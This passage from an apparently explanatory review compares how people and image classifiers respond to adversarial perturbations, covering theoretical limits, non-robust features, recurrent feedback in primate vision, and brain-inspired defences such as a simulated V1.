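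They also showed that no theorem covering all classifiers could set a much stricter limit on the number of changed values. A program that adds up all the values in an image to label it "dark" or "bright" isn't useful, but it is robust enough to come within a constant factor of the limit.

To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who labels images on a monitor, or leaves them unlabelled if they look meaningless. A computer stores each answer, including any mistakes, and repeats it if the same image comes back, so the room follows a fixed rule. Most possible images look like random static, so Dai and Gifford assume that the person would leave at least half of them unlabelled. The theorem then covers the labelled images as a category, and a small change can turn most of them into images that the person would leave unlabelled.

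They give line drawings as an example of how a small change can carry meaning. They drew the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and it was recognisable in both. A line across a picture covers roughly n of its n² pixels, so the drawing changes only a small share of them. They acknowledge that the change is not necessarily small in L2 length. Turning 634 values from 0 to 1 gives a length of 25, four times the limit of 6.3.

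The theorem is about changes to an image that change its label, even when the new label is right. If somebody draws a parachute on an image, for example, a person who then answers "parachute" hasn't made a mistake. Dai and Gifford point out that a machine that sees as people do should be sensitive to such changes too. The theorem also gives all possible images equal weight, and photographs are a tiny share of them, so every photograph of a dog could be among the 1% of "dog" images that withstand these changes. The theorem therefore rules out a classifier that is robust on all possible images, but not one that is robust on the pictures people encounter.

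### How many dimensions does a category have?

Networks may be especially vulnerable because they accept far too many images as members of each category. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this argument in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each category c, they define the network's "perceptual manifold" as the set of images to which it gives that label with more than 90% confidence:

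{ x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of pixel values, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to category c for image x. To collect examples, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it until p(c | x) is high enough.

The researchers then estimate in how many directions the examples vary, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Each λ_i is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally along 20 of these directions and not at all along the others, d is 20. The table compares images from standard networks with ordinary photographs.

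| Image collection | Pixel values | Dimensions of photographs in one category | Dimensions of the network's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | more than 130,000 |

CLIP, the model trained on images paired with text, gave similar results. Its set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

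A set with more dimensions generally fills more of the image space, so other images are likely to be closer to it. In a simplified model, each missing dimension adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between a random image and the set. The researchers therefore predicted that more robust networks would have sets with fewer dimensions. They found this pattern in 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy under attacks of up to 8 of 255 steps ranged from zero to more than 70%. The most robust networks' sets still had about 250 dimensions. Most images in the sets looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer. These came from the categories whose sets had the fewest dimensions.

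The correlation doesn't show that reducing the number of dimensions makes a network robust, because robustness could instead reduce the number of dimensions. If a network resists small changes, the program has to alter the noise a lot before the network becomes confident, so less of the original randomness remains. The 90% threshold is also unusually strict for robust networks, which are typically only 60 to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly.

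The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because Salvatore and colleagues tested no people and used photographs to represent the images that people would recognise. People also recognise drawings and noisy pictures. For example, they could probably see the outline of the parachute drawn over static whatever the static looked like, and the static can vary independently at almost every pixel. By the same measure, this set of recognisable parachutes would have nearly as many dimensions as there are pixel values. The figure of 20 describes a collection of photographs, so the gap between 20 and 130,000 does not measure how human and machine perception differ. The noise-like images are better evidence, because they show directly that standard networks classify with high confidence pictures in which people see nothing.

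### Useful patterns that people ignore

Geometry can explain why errors lie close to correctly classified images, but not why networks make these particular errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks use patterns that help predict the category but that small changes can reverse. Suppose that some average of pixel values is 0.51 in pictures of cats and 0.49 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each. A network using only this average could tell cats from dogs with about 98% accuracy. But lowering every value in a cat picture by 0.02, about five brightness steps, would make the network classify it as a dog, though people would barely notice the change.

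Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst change to the image within a chosen limit. Standard training rewards a network for using both robust and non-robust features.

To test the idea, they slightly altered each training image so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, a picture of a dog labelled "cat" looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version, they chose each wrong label at random. In another, they gave every category a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat", and the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

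| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something useful from changes that looked meaningless to people. This also helps explain transfer, since different networks trained on similar photographs are likely to find the same patterns. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, published in 2026, extends the test to five collections of medical images.

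Some of the accuracy with random labels arises because the alterations can contain faint traces of features that people would also recognise, such as a slight blue tint in an image altered to look like an aeroplane. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that these robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points. These features can't easily explain the result with fixed wrong labels, where the original image provides much stronger visible evidence for the wrong answer.

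Other adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed perturbations to fool one network while leaving the answers of ten similar networks unchanged. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network, they had the intended effect only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. When he trained a new network on the perturbed images with fixed wrong labels, it classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% when the training images had ordinary perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features.

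Nakkiran also built a task in which weak points were avoidable. Each image was all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10% were mislabelled. A simple rule based on overall brightness could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, classified almost every test image differently after changes of only 0.01.

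How common each kind of weakness is depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked one network and checked whether the changes also affected four others that differed only in their random starting points. When only very small changes were allowed, many successful attacks exploited a blind spot specific to the attacked network, but when larger changes were allowed, most used patterns that the other networks had also learned. Adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack, although large enough changes could still manipulate the shared patterns.

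Ilyas and colleagues also reported that standard training could produce a fairly robust network if the training images contained only robust features. This finding has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, their network was only 2.0% accurate under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust patterns, which they think explains the difference.

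The patterns may also be useful mainly to networks that learn from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks by other methods, such as predicting hidden parts of an image. The training pictures contained mostly non-robust features. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned. With the least successful method, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 31% of what the same method achieved with ordinary images. For pictures containing mostly robust features, the figure was 79%. People don't learn to see mainly from labelled photographs, which might be one reason they rely less on these patterns.

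*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two other explanations: human eyesight may not be sharp enough to detect these patterns, or people may be unable to combine fine details scattered across an image. The patterns still have some effect on people, since perturbations designed for networks shift human choices by a few percentage points. Giving them little weight may be an advantage on ordinary pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' mistakes to non-robust features that happen to indicate the wrong category.

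## What do feedback, extra time and reflection add to human vision?

People's brains keep processing a picture after the first pass of signals, but most image classifiers don't. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that this extra processing matters, because their altered photographs misled people who saw them for about 70 milliseconds but seemed not to mislead people who could look for as long as they liked. They suggested that sideways connections and feedback might make people more robust, for instance by correcting an early mistake. Their other explanation was that people with plenty of time might still be highly vulnerable, but that attacks designed with feedforward networks might not transfer to a brain that is using its feedback.

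If the first explanation is right, engineers might be able to copy the mechanism. If the second is right, people look robust mainly because attackers lack a good model of the brain, and perturbations designed with a better one would mislead people however long they looked. Both explanations assume that the errors disappear with time, but later experiments have called this assumption into question.

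### Hidden objects take longer to recognise

Much of the evidence that recurrent processing helps people comes from studies of partly hidden objects. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Fifteen people saw pictures for 34 milliseconds each, with 0%, 60% or 80% of the object covered. In half of the trials, a changing mask followed the picture. The researchers used a program to predict, from the brain signals at each millisecond, which of two pictures the person had seen.

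When the object was fully visible, the program began to succeed 79 milliseconds after the picture appeared and did best at 139 milliseconds. When 60% of the object was covered, these times rose to 123 and 199 milliseconds. The first signals about an object's category can reach the higher visual areas in about 100 milliseconds, so Rajaei and colleagues attribute the delay to recurrent processing. Results with a mask support this explanation. The mask stopped the program from reliably telling the 60% covered objects apart and made people worse at naming them, but it made no significant difference to either measure when the whole object was visible.

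A covered object might also seem to take longer just because its signal is weaker and needs more time to stand out from the noise. To check this, Rajaei and colleagues trained the program on visible objects and tested it on covered ones, then did the reverse. If the signal had only been weaker, the program should have done better in one direction than in the other. Instead, the brain activity looked similar but came later. The recordings did miss some information. When 80% of the object was covered, the program failed, but people still named the objects more often than chance.

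Tang and colleagues had earlier found a longer delay, about 100 milliseconds, using electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. Tang's team deleted parts of the objects instead of covering them. Rajaei and colleagues suggest that this is harder for the brain because the picture shows nothing covering the missing parts.

Research on monkeys connects these delays more directly to the comparison with machines. In 2019, Kar and colleagues found images that monkeys and people recognised well but feedforward networks did not. Information that identified the object appeared in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for others that the animals recognised equally well, so the delay can't just mean that these images were harder for them. Some slower process in the brain seems to help with images on which those networks failed.

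### What does a mask interrupt?

The usual explanation for masking is that it creates a mismatch between visual areas. By the time later areas send information about the first picture back to earlier ones, the earlier areas are already responding to the mask. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, 2014) describes an experiment in which a mask that began 100 milliseconds after the picture had little effect on clear objects but a much larger effect on heavily covered or low-contrast ones.

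Recurrent processing also affects how the brain responds to objects in plain view. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, people saw 24 everyday objects on natural backgrounds. A mask followed each picture after a gap of 17 or 600 milliseconds. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people and scanned 27 with functional MRI; four people did both. During the electrical recordings, people answered occasional questions about the pictures and were right about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one.

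The early mask changed the pattern of brain activity, not just its strength. From about 120 milliseconds after the picture appeared, a program trained to identify the objects from brain activity in one masking condition did much worse in the other. In the scans, activity in an object-sensitive region late in the visual pathway most resembled the fourth of AlexNet's eight layers with the early mask, and the last layer with the late mask. This suggests that recurrent processing helps turn simple visual features into more complex ones. But the study did not compare correct answers with mistakes, so it can't show that this change in activity helped people recognise the objects.

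Masking is an imperfect way to block recurrent processing. According to an older theory, a mask interferes with feedforward signals, and some researchers still doubt that masking isolates recurrent activity. Recurrent processing also starts so early that even the first signals may depend on it.

Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues found signs of this using more extreme masking in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018). Seventeen people watched sequences of 11 pictures at 17 or 34 milliseconds per picture, so that each picture masked the one before it, and said whether the sequence had contained a face. Even at the faster rate, their sensitivity, d′, was 1.95, which corresponds to about 84% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. For comparison, the researchers recorded people's responses to the same faces and objects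 shown one at a time for half a second each.

The table gives the time, in milliseconds after the picture appeared, at which MEG signals carried different kinds of information.

| Time per picture | Signals first distinguish individual pictures | They do so best | They best separate faces from objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28 | 121 | 136 |
| 34 | 64 | 100 | 169 |
| 17 | 70 | 96 | 197 |

At the faster rates, the early response peaked sooner, probably because the next picture cut it short. But information about the category peaked later, by as much as 61 milliseconds. If the brain had worked out the category in a single forward pass, this information should have arrived at about the same time at every rate. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues conclude that people relied on recurrent processing even in these rapid sequences. They also think this processing had already affected the first signals,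 because those signals began at different times.

Elsayed and colleagues used brief, masked pictures, which reduced the contribution of feedback but probably did not remove it. Even when people make the same mistake as a network under these conditions, their brains may therefore have reached the answer in a different way.

### Local loops and long-range feedback

"Feedback" can refer to short loops between neighbouring visual areas or to signals from frontal and parietal areas. Wyatte and colleagues separate the two mainly by their timing. A visual area can send signals back to the previous one within about 10 milliseconds of its own first response, and these local signals affect V1 about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. They occur even in anaesthetised animals. The frontal and parietal signals, which direct attention, reach the early visual areas after 150 to 170 milliseconds at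 the earliest, and usually after 200 to 300.

Experiments that briefly disrupt part of the brain with a magnetic pulse to the scalp fit this division. In one, pulses over V1 and V2 between 90 and 210 milliseconds after a picture appeared made people worse at judging whether it contained an animal. In another, pulses over V1 disrupted recognition at about 100 and again at about 220 milliseconds. Wyatte and colleagues link the earlier effect to local loops and the later one to attention. They acknowledge that an early pulse could also interrupt slow feedforward signals from low-contrast parts of a picture. They doubt that this explains the result for clear pictures, because the low-contrast parts carry relatively little information.

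Rajaei and colleagues think that local loops contributed more than long-range feedback in their experiment. Between 110 and 200 milliseconds, information about the object remained strongest at the same sensors, and a network with only local loops matched people's accuracy on the covered objects. But they don't rule out long-range feedback, especially for more complicated pictures, such as objects on natural backgrounds.

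Timing alone can't identify where a signal comes from, so researchers have also silenced brain areas directly. Kar and DiCarlo tested the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that exchanges signals with the ventral stream. A video from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describes how they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex while monkeys identified objects. The monkeys' neurons normally identified the content of some images early and of others late. According to MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates*, the late images were those from the earlier study that feedforward models had handled poorly.

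The drug degraded object information in the inferior temporal cortex from about 150 milliseconds. The monkeys also made more mistakes, particularly on the late images, and their neural activity and behaviour became more like those of feedforward networks. If the drug had just made the monkeys sleepy or less motivated, the impairment should not have been concentrated in this way. The results are therefore good evidence that long-range feedback helps with some difficult images.

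The prefrontal area's contribution is less clear. Wehrheim and Kar write that researchers still lack a computational account of its role. It might help the visual areas identify objects, or it might direct their processing to a particular part of the scene. Attention is a realistic possibility because another frontal area has this kind of effect. *The effects of prefrontal cortex inactivation on object responses* reports that silencing parts of the frontal eye field, which helps guide attention and eye movements, changed how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex responded to objects. The effect was strongest when other objects competed with the one the monkey was looking for.

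Both kinds of feedback may help with hidden objects. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* reviews research in which neurons in V2 responded to covered objects 30 milliseconds before neurons in V1, which suggests that V2 was sending information back to V1. In that research, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex also affected which shapes neurons in V4 responded to.

### Extra computation without feedback

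A machine doesn't necessarily need feedback to recognise hidden objects. Feedback lets a network perform more steps in a row by using the same units several times, but adding layers also allows more steps.

Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, trained small networks to recognise digits, clothes and household objects behind other objects. Recurrent networks, which had sideways or feedback connections, were clearly more accurate than feedforward networks with a similar number of adjustable weights, and they could correct a wrong first guess. But the recurrent networks may have done better partly because they performed more steps of computation. They ran their two hidden layers four times, while the deepest feedforward network had only four hidden layers.

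Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, tested this possibility with 23 network designs. The networks had to name two items of clothing in each image, one covering 50 to 75% of the other. Recurrent networks beat feedforward networks with the same number of layers, but a feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network, which ran for ten time steps. The number of successive computations predicted accuracy much better than the number of weights, although the benefit levelled off after about eight computations.

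Kang and colleagues found that the order of the computations mattered. If a bag covers one sleeve of a T-shirt, a system that has recognised the bag can treat the missing sleeve as hidden, but one that hasn't might look for an object with only one sleeve. Researchers call this "explaining away", because the bag accounts for the odd shape. Most recurrent networks were better at naming the hidden object when they had to name the front one first. Naming the hidden object first did not help them name the front one, which was fully visible.

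To test whether the networks were using what they had learned about the front object, the researchers replaced a network's internal activity between its two answers. The new activity came from an image with the same hidden object behind a different front object. This made the network worse at naming the hidden object. Feedforward networks also benefited from identifying the front object at an earlier layer, so explaining away does not strictly require recurrence.

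Kang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in people. Participants first saw a single object, then a picture in which one object partly covered another, and had to name the object behind. On some trials, the first object was the one that later appeared in front. People were right on 76.5% of these trials, compared with 72.5% when the first object was random. They also answered about 40 milliseconds faster. The gain in accuracy was about four percentage points when the front object covered a small or medium share of the one behind, and three when it covered the most.

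This is consistent with explaining away, but it doesn't show that feedback in the brain was responsible. People may simply have known what to ignore because they had seen the front object in advance. The results come from the 41 of 182 participants who passed the study's quality checks, so the effect may be a different size in less careful people.

Maniquet and colleagues compared people and networks on a wider range of difficult pictures. They altered the pictures in 16 ways by hiding or deleting parts of objects, adding cluttered backgrounds, and scrambling either the coarse or the fine structure of the image. They analysed answers from 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, sometimes followed by a mask. The mask lowered accuracy on the eight hardest alterations but not significantly on the others. People also tended to take longer to answer on the alterations where the mask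 lowered accuracy most, with a correlation of about 0.92. Both results suggest that people needed more processing for the harder pictures.

Among the 15 networks, however, recurrent and feedforward networks did not differ significantly in accuracy once the researchers accounted for the number of weights. Recurrence added weights, and larger networks were more accurate. The most accurate was VGG16, a large feedforward network. Recurrence did not make the networks' mistakes more like people's either. Larger recurrent networks confused categories in a less human way than smaller ones, while feedforward networks showed no such trend.

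The brain may use recurrence differently from these networks, so these results don't show that recurrence is unimportant in the brain. But they make it harder to infer what the brain gains from recurrence by comparing network designs. They also weaken a simple version of Elsayed and colleagues' second explanation, that lacking feedback is enough to make a network a poor model for designing attacks on people. A deep feedforward network may carry out some of the same computations as a recurrent one, and adding recurrence doesn't automatically make a network's mistakes more like a person's.

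### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

None of these experiments on feedback used adversarial perturbations. Covering part of an object removes evidence about what it is, while an adversarial perturbation leaves most of that evidence in place and adds something misleading, so a mechanism that helps with partly covered objects may not help with adversarial perturbations.

Wyatte and colleagues illustrate how feedback could fill in missing evidence. Suppose a person can see only the wheels of a bicycle. Neurons that respond to wheels become active, and feedback from them stimulates neurons for features that usually accompany wheels, such as handlebars and a saddle. These responses then strengthen the brain's response to the whole bicycle. Some evidence for this strengthening comes from animals. When researchers cooled a monkey's motion-sensitive area V5 to stop it working, neurons in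 V1, V2 and V3 responded much less to a moving bar, especially a faint one.

This process could reduce or increase the effect of an adversarial perturbation. If a faint pattern on a photograph of a cat slightly activates neurons that respond to dogs, feedback from the rest of the picture might suppress them because everything else fits a cat. But if feedback strengthens whatever partial evidence is present, it might also strengthen the false evidence for a dog. We can't tell which happens from evidence about covered objects.

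Feedback can contribute to seeing something that isn't there. In a Kanizsa figure, four black discs with a quarter cut out of each can make people see the edges of a white square, although there are no lines between the discs. Neurons in V1 respond to these illusory edges after about 100 milliseconds, shortly after they would respond to real ones. Wyatte and colleagues think that feedback from later areas helps create the illusory edges. The same process probably also helps people see real edges when they are hard to see.

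### Do altered photographs lose their effect with time?

Adversarial images give less support to the idea that feedback corrects mistakes. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time with the altered images of cats and dogs, upright perturbations still caused more mistakes than upside-down ones, by a margin within the range found with brief viewing. The two experiments used different people and conditions, so we can't tell exactly how much the extra time reduced the effect. People could also look for as long as they wanted in the side-by-side comparisons, and they still showed tiny biases.

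People with unlimited time still classified most of the altered cats and dogs correctly. Feedback may therefore have helped them recognise the animal without removing the perturbation's influence. For example, better use of the visible ears and whiskers could reduce mistakes of every kind even if the misleading pattern still affected people's answers somewhat.

In the brief-viewing experiments where neither answer was correct, the perturbations reliably biased people's quick answers but not their slowest ones. People who answered slowly did not see the picture for longer, because a mask had already replaced it. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation gave them a confident impression, and that the slow answers came from trials on which it had little effect. If so, the difference does not show that people overcame the bias by thinking for longer.

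The larger changes that Gaziv and colleagues designed were about as effective at 800 milliseconds as at 100. They used a feedforward ResNet-50 to design the changes, so a network without feedback can produce attacks that transfer to people with ample time for recurrent processing. Whatever feedback those people used did not restore their original answers. The network had been adversarially trained, whereas a standard ResNet-50, which also lacks feedback but did not have this training, produced changes that barely affected people.

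But these experiments did not compare vision with and without feedback. Each picture was followed by a blank screen instead of a mask, so the brain could keep processing the picture after it disappeared. Even people who saw a picture for only 100 milliseconds probably used recurrent processing. The result shows that another 700 milliseconds of viewing made little difference, but it does not show that recurrent processing made little difference. And if the pictures really had come to resemble another animal, seeing that animal was not a mistake that feedback could correct.

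A better test would show people small perturbations and their upside-down controls, with and without a mask, and measure how much their effects differ in each case. If feedback specifically counters adversarial changes, the difference should be smaller without the mask. The measure of bias should not depend on overall accuracy, because a mask lowers accuracy in general. To test the second explanation, researchers could design perturbations with a model that predicts the later phase of brain activity well. If those perturbations strongly misled people who had plenty of time, the earlier failures would seem to be due to flaws in the attacks.

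### Objects in unusual poses

Extra time can help beyond the first few hundred milliseconds of feedback. Someone who doesn't recognise an overturned chair may look at its legs, imagine it upright and reconsider.

In 2024, Ollikka and colleagues compared people with image classifiers and vision-language models on pictures of objects in unusual poses. With unlimited time, people recognised the objects very well, while most of the models did much worse than they had on objects in ordinary poses. When they limited how long people could see each picture, people's accuracy fell to about the same level as the models'. This suggests that people need an additional mental process, which takes time, to recognise such objects.

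Limiting people's time cut off later processing and made them less accurate, but they still made different mistakes from the feedforward networks, much as the experiments with rapid sequences would suggest. One model, Google's Gemini, recognized objects in unusual poses well, so a machine can do the task without copying whatever people do with the extra time.

It is uncertain how much of that human process is reflection, because a longer look also gives people time to move their eyes, collect more detail and complete recurrent processing. To separate these, researchers could show the same picture for the same time and vary only how long people have to answer. In experiments by Maniquet and colleagues, a mask made people worse on the hard pictures even though they had up to ten seconds to answer after a picture had gone. They were asked to answer quickly, so few probably used all that time.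 But the result suggests that thinking afterwards doesn't fully make up for the information that the mask stops the brain from extracting.

### Correcting an answer and changing what is seen

Visual illusions show that people can correct a judgement without changing how something looks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one with arrowheads pointing inwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads pointing outwards. It still looks longer after a person has measured both lines and knows they are equal. That person can now answer correctly when asked which line is longer, but will probably give the same answer as before when asked which looks longer.

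Psychologists disagree about whether knowledge ever changes what people see. In 2016, Firestone and Scholl reviewed many experiments that seemed to show this and argued that none was convincing. In one well-known experiment, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. When other researchers gave people a different reason for carrying the backpack, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the original participants had guessed what the experimenters expected. The backpack had probably changed what they said about the hill, not how steep it looked. Firestone and Scholl argued that other effects came from memory, or from attention to a different part of the picture. In their view, choosing where to attend is like choosing where to point one's eyes, because it changes the information that vision receives without beliefs directly altering how vision interprets it.

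Psychologists and philosophers published many replies alongside the article. Gary Lupyan, for instance, objected that showing an effect depends on attention does not rule out an effect of knowledge, because knowledge may change perception partly through attention. Pictures reduced to black and white blotches are a difficult case for both sides. Many look meaningless until a person sees the original photograph, after which the object is obvious and stays so. What the person learned has clearly changed how the blotches look, but they learned it by seeing another picture. This is therefore weaker evidence that a belief acquired in some other way, such as by measuring a line, could change how something looks.

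Feedback in the brain doesn't settle the dispute. Silencing the prefrontal cortex changed the information in a monkey's visual areas, but that doesn't mean the monkey's beliefs normally change what it sees. The signals could direct attention or help combine parts of an object without using anything the monkey knows about the scene. Local loops are even weaker evidence that knowledge affects vision, because they operate under anaesthesia.

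If robustness is measured by category judgements, a corrected answer counts even if the picture looks the same as before. Whether reflection can help therefore depends on what people are asked. Veerabadran and colleagues asked which of two altered omelette pictures looked more like a cat, and people could not reason their way to a right answer because neither showed a cat. Gaziv and colleagues asked which animal a picture showed, so people could in principle have noticed signs of the original frog and discounted the features the program had added. Researchers could test this by telling people that a program has altered each picture, giving them unlimited time, and asking both what the picture looks like now and what they think it showed originally.

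## Do machines become more robust when they are built more like the brain?

Adding features of the visual system to a standard network can make it much harder to fool with very small changes to an image. But most of the benefit disappears at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use, and plain adversarial training works better there.

These experiments also test explanations of human robustness. If blurry peripheral vision helps make people robust, for example, adding it to a network should make the network more robust too. But either result can mislead. A network may fail to improve because engineers copied the feature badly. If it does improve, human robustness may still come from something else, especially if a feature with no basis in biology works just as well.

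### Why the attack has to suit the defence

Attacks on networks usually follow the gradient of the loss. Some defences contain a step, such as a random or nearly flat function, that makes the gradient uninformative. The attack then misses errors, and the network looks more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking. To address it, testers use adaptive evaluation, designing the attack for the particular defence.

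Standard tests can completely miss a model's vulnerability to attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) put extra differentiable layers in front of classifiers and combined several of the resulting models at random. By its estimate, these combinations came close to the best known accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their accuracy under adaptive attacks was virtually zero.

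A defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024 shows how hard masking can be to spot. Their network receives several slightly shifted copies of a picture at different resolutions, an idea partly inspired by the eye's small movements. It also makes a separate guess from each of several layers and combines the guesses so that none can dominate. They reported that, without adversarial training, the network reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 of 255 steps.

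When an attack started from a blank image and could change it without limit, aiming for "cat" produced cat-like features. This suggested that the network used the same features as people and that its gradient was informative, but it is weak evidence of how a network handles small changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) found gradient masking, and a stronger, adaptive attack reduced the network's accuracy to below 20%. Fort replied in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack program had allowed changes far above the stated limit, and that some robustness remained when he enforced the limit. The size of the remaining benefit is therefore disputed.

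### A simulated V1

The best-studied brain-inspired defence copies the primary visual cortex (V1). In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1 (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*). Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses also tended to withstand tiny perturbations better, with a correlation of 0.85. To test whether the resemblance caused the robustness, they replaced the first part of several networks with a simulation of V1.

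The simulation begins with filters that each respond to stripes of a particular width and angle, and the mix of widths and angles matches measurements from monkeys. It then imitates V1's "simple" cells, which respond only when the stripes are in the right position, and its "complex" cells, which are less sensitive to position. Finally, it adds random noise to each unit, with more noise when the unit is more active, as in real neurons. The filters stay fixed while the rest of the network learns from ImageNet in the usual way.

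With this simulation, a ResNet-50's average accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 51.1%, close to the 52.3% of an adversarially trained version. It lost about four percentage points of accuracy on clean photographs, while the adversarially trained version lost 13. But the attacks were very weak. Among those that limited the change to each pixel value, even the strongest allowed a change of only one step out of 255, whereas adversarial training had used changes of up to four steps. According to the decision from NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, reviewers had some concerns about how the researchers had assessed robustness.

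Dapello and colleagues also removed parts of the simulation one at a time. Removing the noise reduced accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, far more than any other change did. Yet the simulation predicted the responses of real V1 neurons about as well as before. The noise therefore can't have helped by making the simulation match V1 more closely.

Noise can also mask gradients, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten samples of noise at each step of the attack. When they switched the noise off after training, the network kept more than half of its improvement, so training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned. But noise alone was not enough, since adding it to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full improvement.

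The exact mixture of filters seems to matter less. When Dapello and colleagues chose filter properties evenly from the biological range instead of copying the proportions found in monkeys, accuracy under attack did not change measurably, and accuracy on ordinary distortions fell slightly. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) later reported a similar effect on a smaller set of images, with a relative drop of 8.7% in robustness to distortions. Copying V1 closely may help a little with noise and blur, but there is no comparable evidence that it helps against attacks.

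### The same defence under stronger attacks

Su and Kempe (2022), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the simulated V1 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 of 255 steps, a common limit for that dataset. They used a small network with three convolutional layers. Its accuracy under attack was 9.5%, about the same as guessing. An adversarially trained network with the same accuracy on clean images was still at least 26.2% accurate under attack.

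The results also show why a single standard test isn't enough. Under AutoAttack, the network with the simulated V1 scored 27.6%, slightly better than the adversarially trained one. A simpler attack found many more errors. Robustness should be judged by the lowest score, because any error that an attack finds is real.

Su and Kempe then replaced the simulated V1 with wavelets, which split an image into patterns of different sizes and orientations, and added random noise of constant strength. This version needed no data from monkeys, yet it kept 20.7% accuracy under the same simpler attack, and its accuracy on clean images was almost the same. The benefit may therefore come from combining noise with filters of this kind, whether or not they imitate a brain. Accuracy was again much higher under AutoAttack than under the simpler attack, so a better adapted attack might lower the wavelet version's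 20.7% too.

Perhaps the simulation left out something important that happens before V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a model of the retina and the relay in the thalamus. This model adjusts for the picture's overall brightness and local contrast, and adds its own noise. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each version of ResNet-50 classified correctly.

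| Largest change to each value | Standard network | With simulated V1 | With simulated retina, thalamus and V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| ¼ of a step | 23.4 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| 1 step | 0.4 | 30.4 | 38.8 |
| 4 steps | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 16 steps | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The extra stages helped most at one step, but at four steps the network still got almost everything wrong. The researchers ran several checks for gradient masking and found no sign of it, so the gains at small budgets are probably real, though confined to a narrow range.

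Averages over many attack strengths hide where each network does well. Across 12 kinds of attack, the network with all three simulated stages averaged 28.3% accuracy, not far below the 31.3% of an adversarially trained network. But under the weakest attacks it scored between 62.7% and 65.1%, higher than the adversarially trained network's 62.4% on clean photographs. The adversarially trained network must have done better on larger changes, where robustness is harder to achieve.

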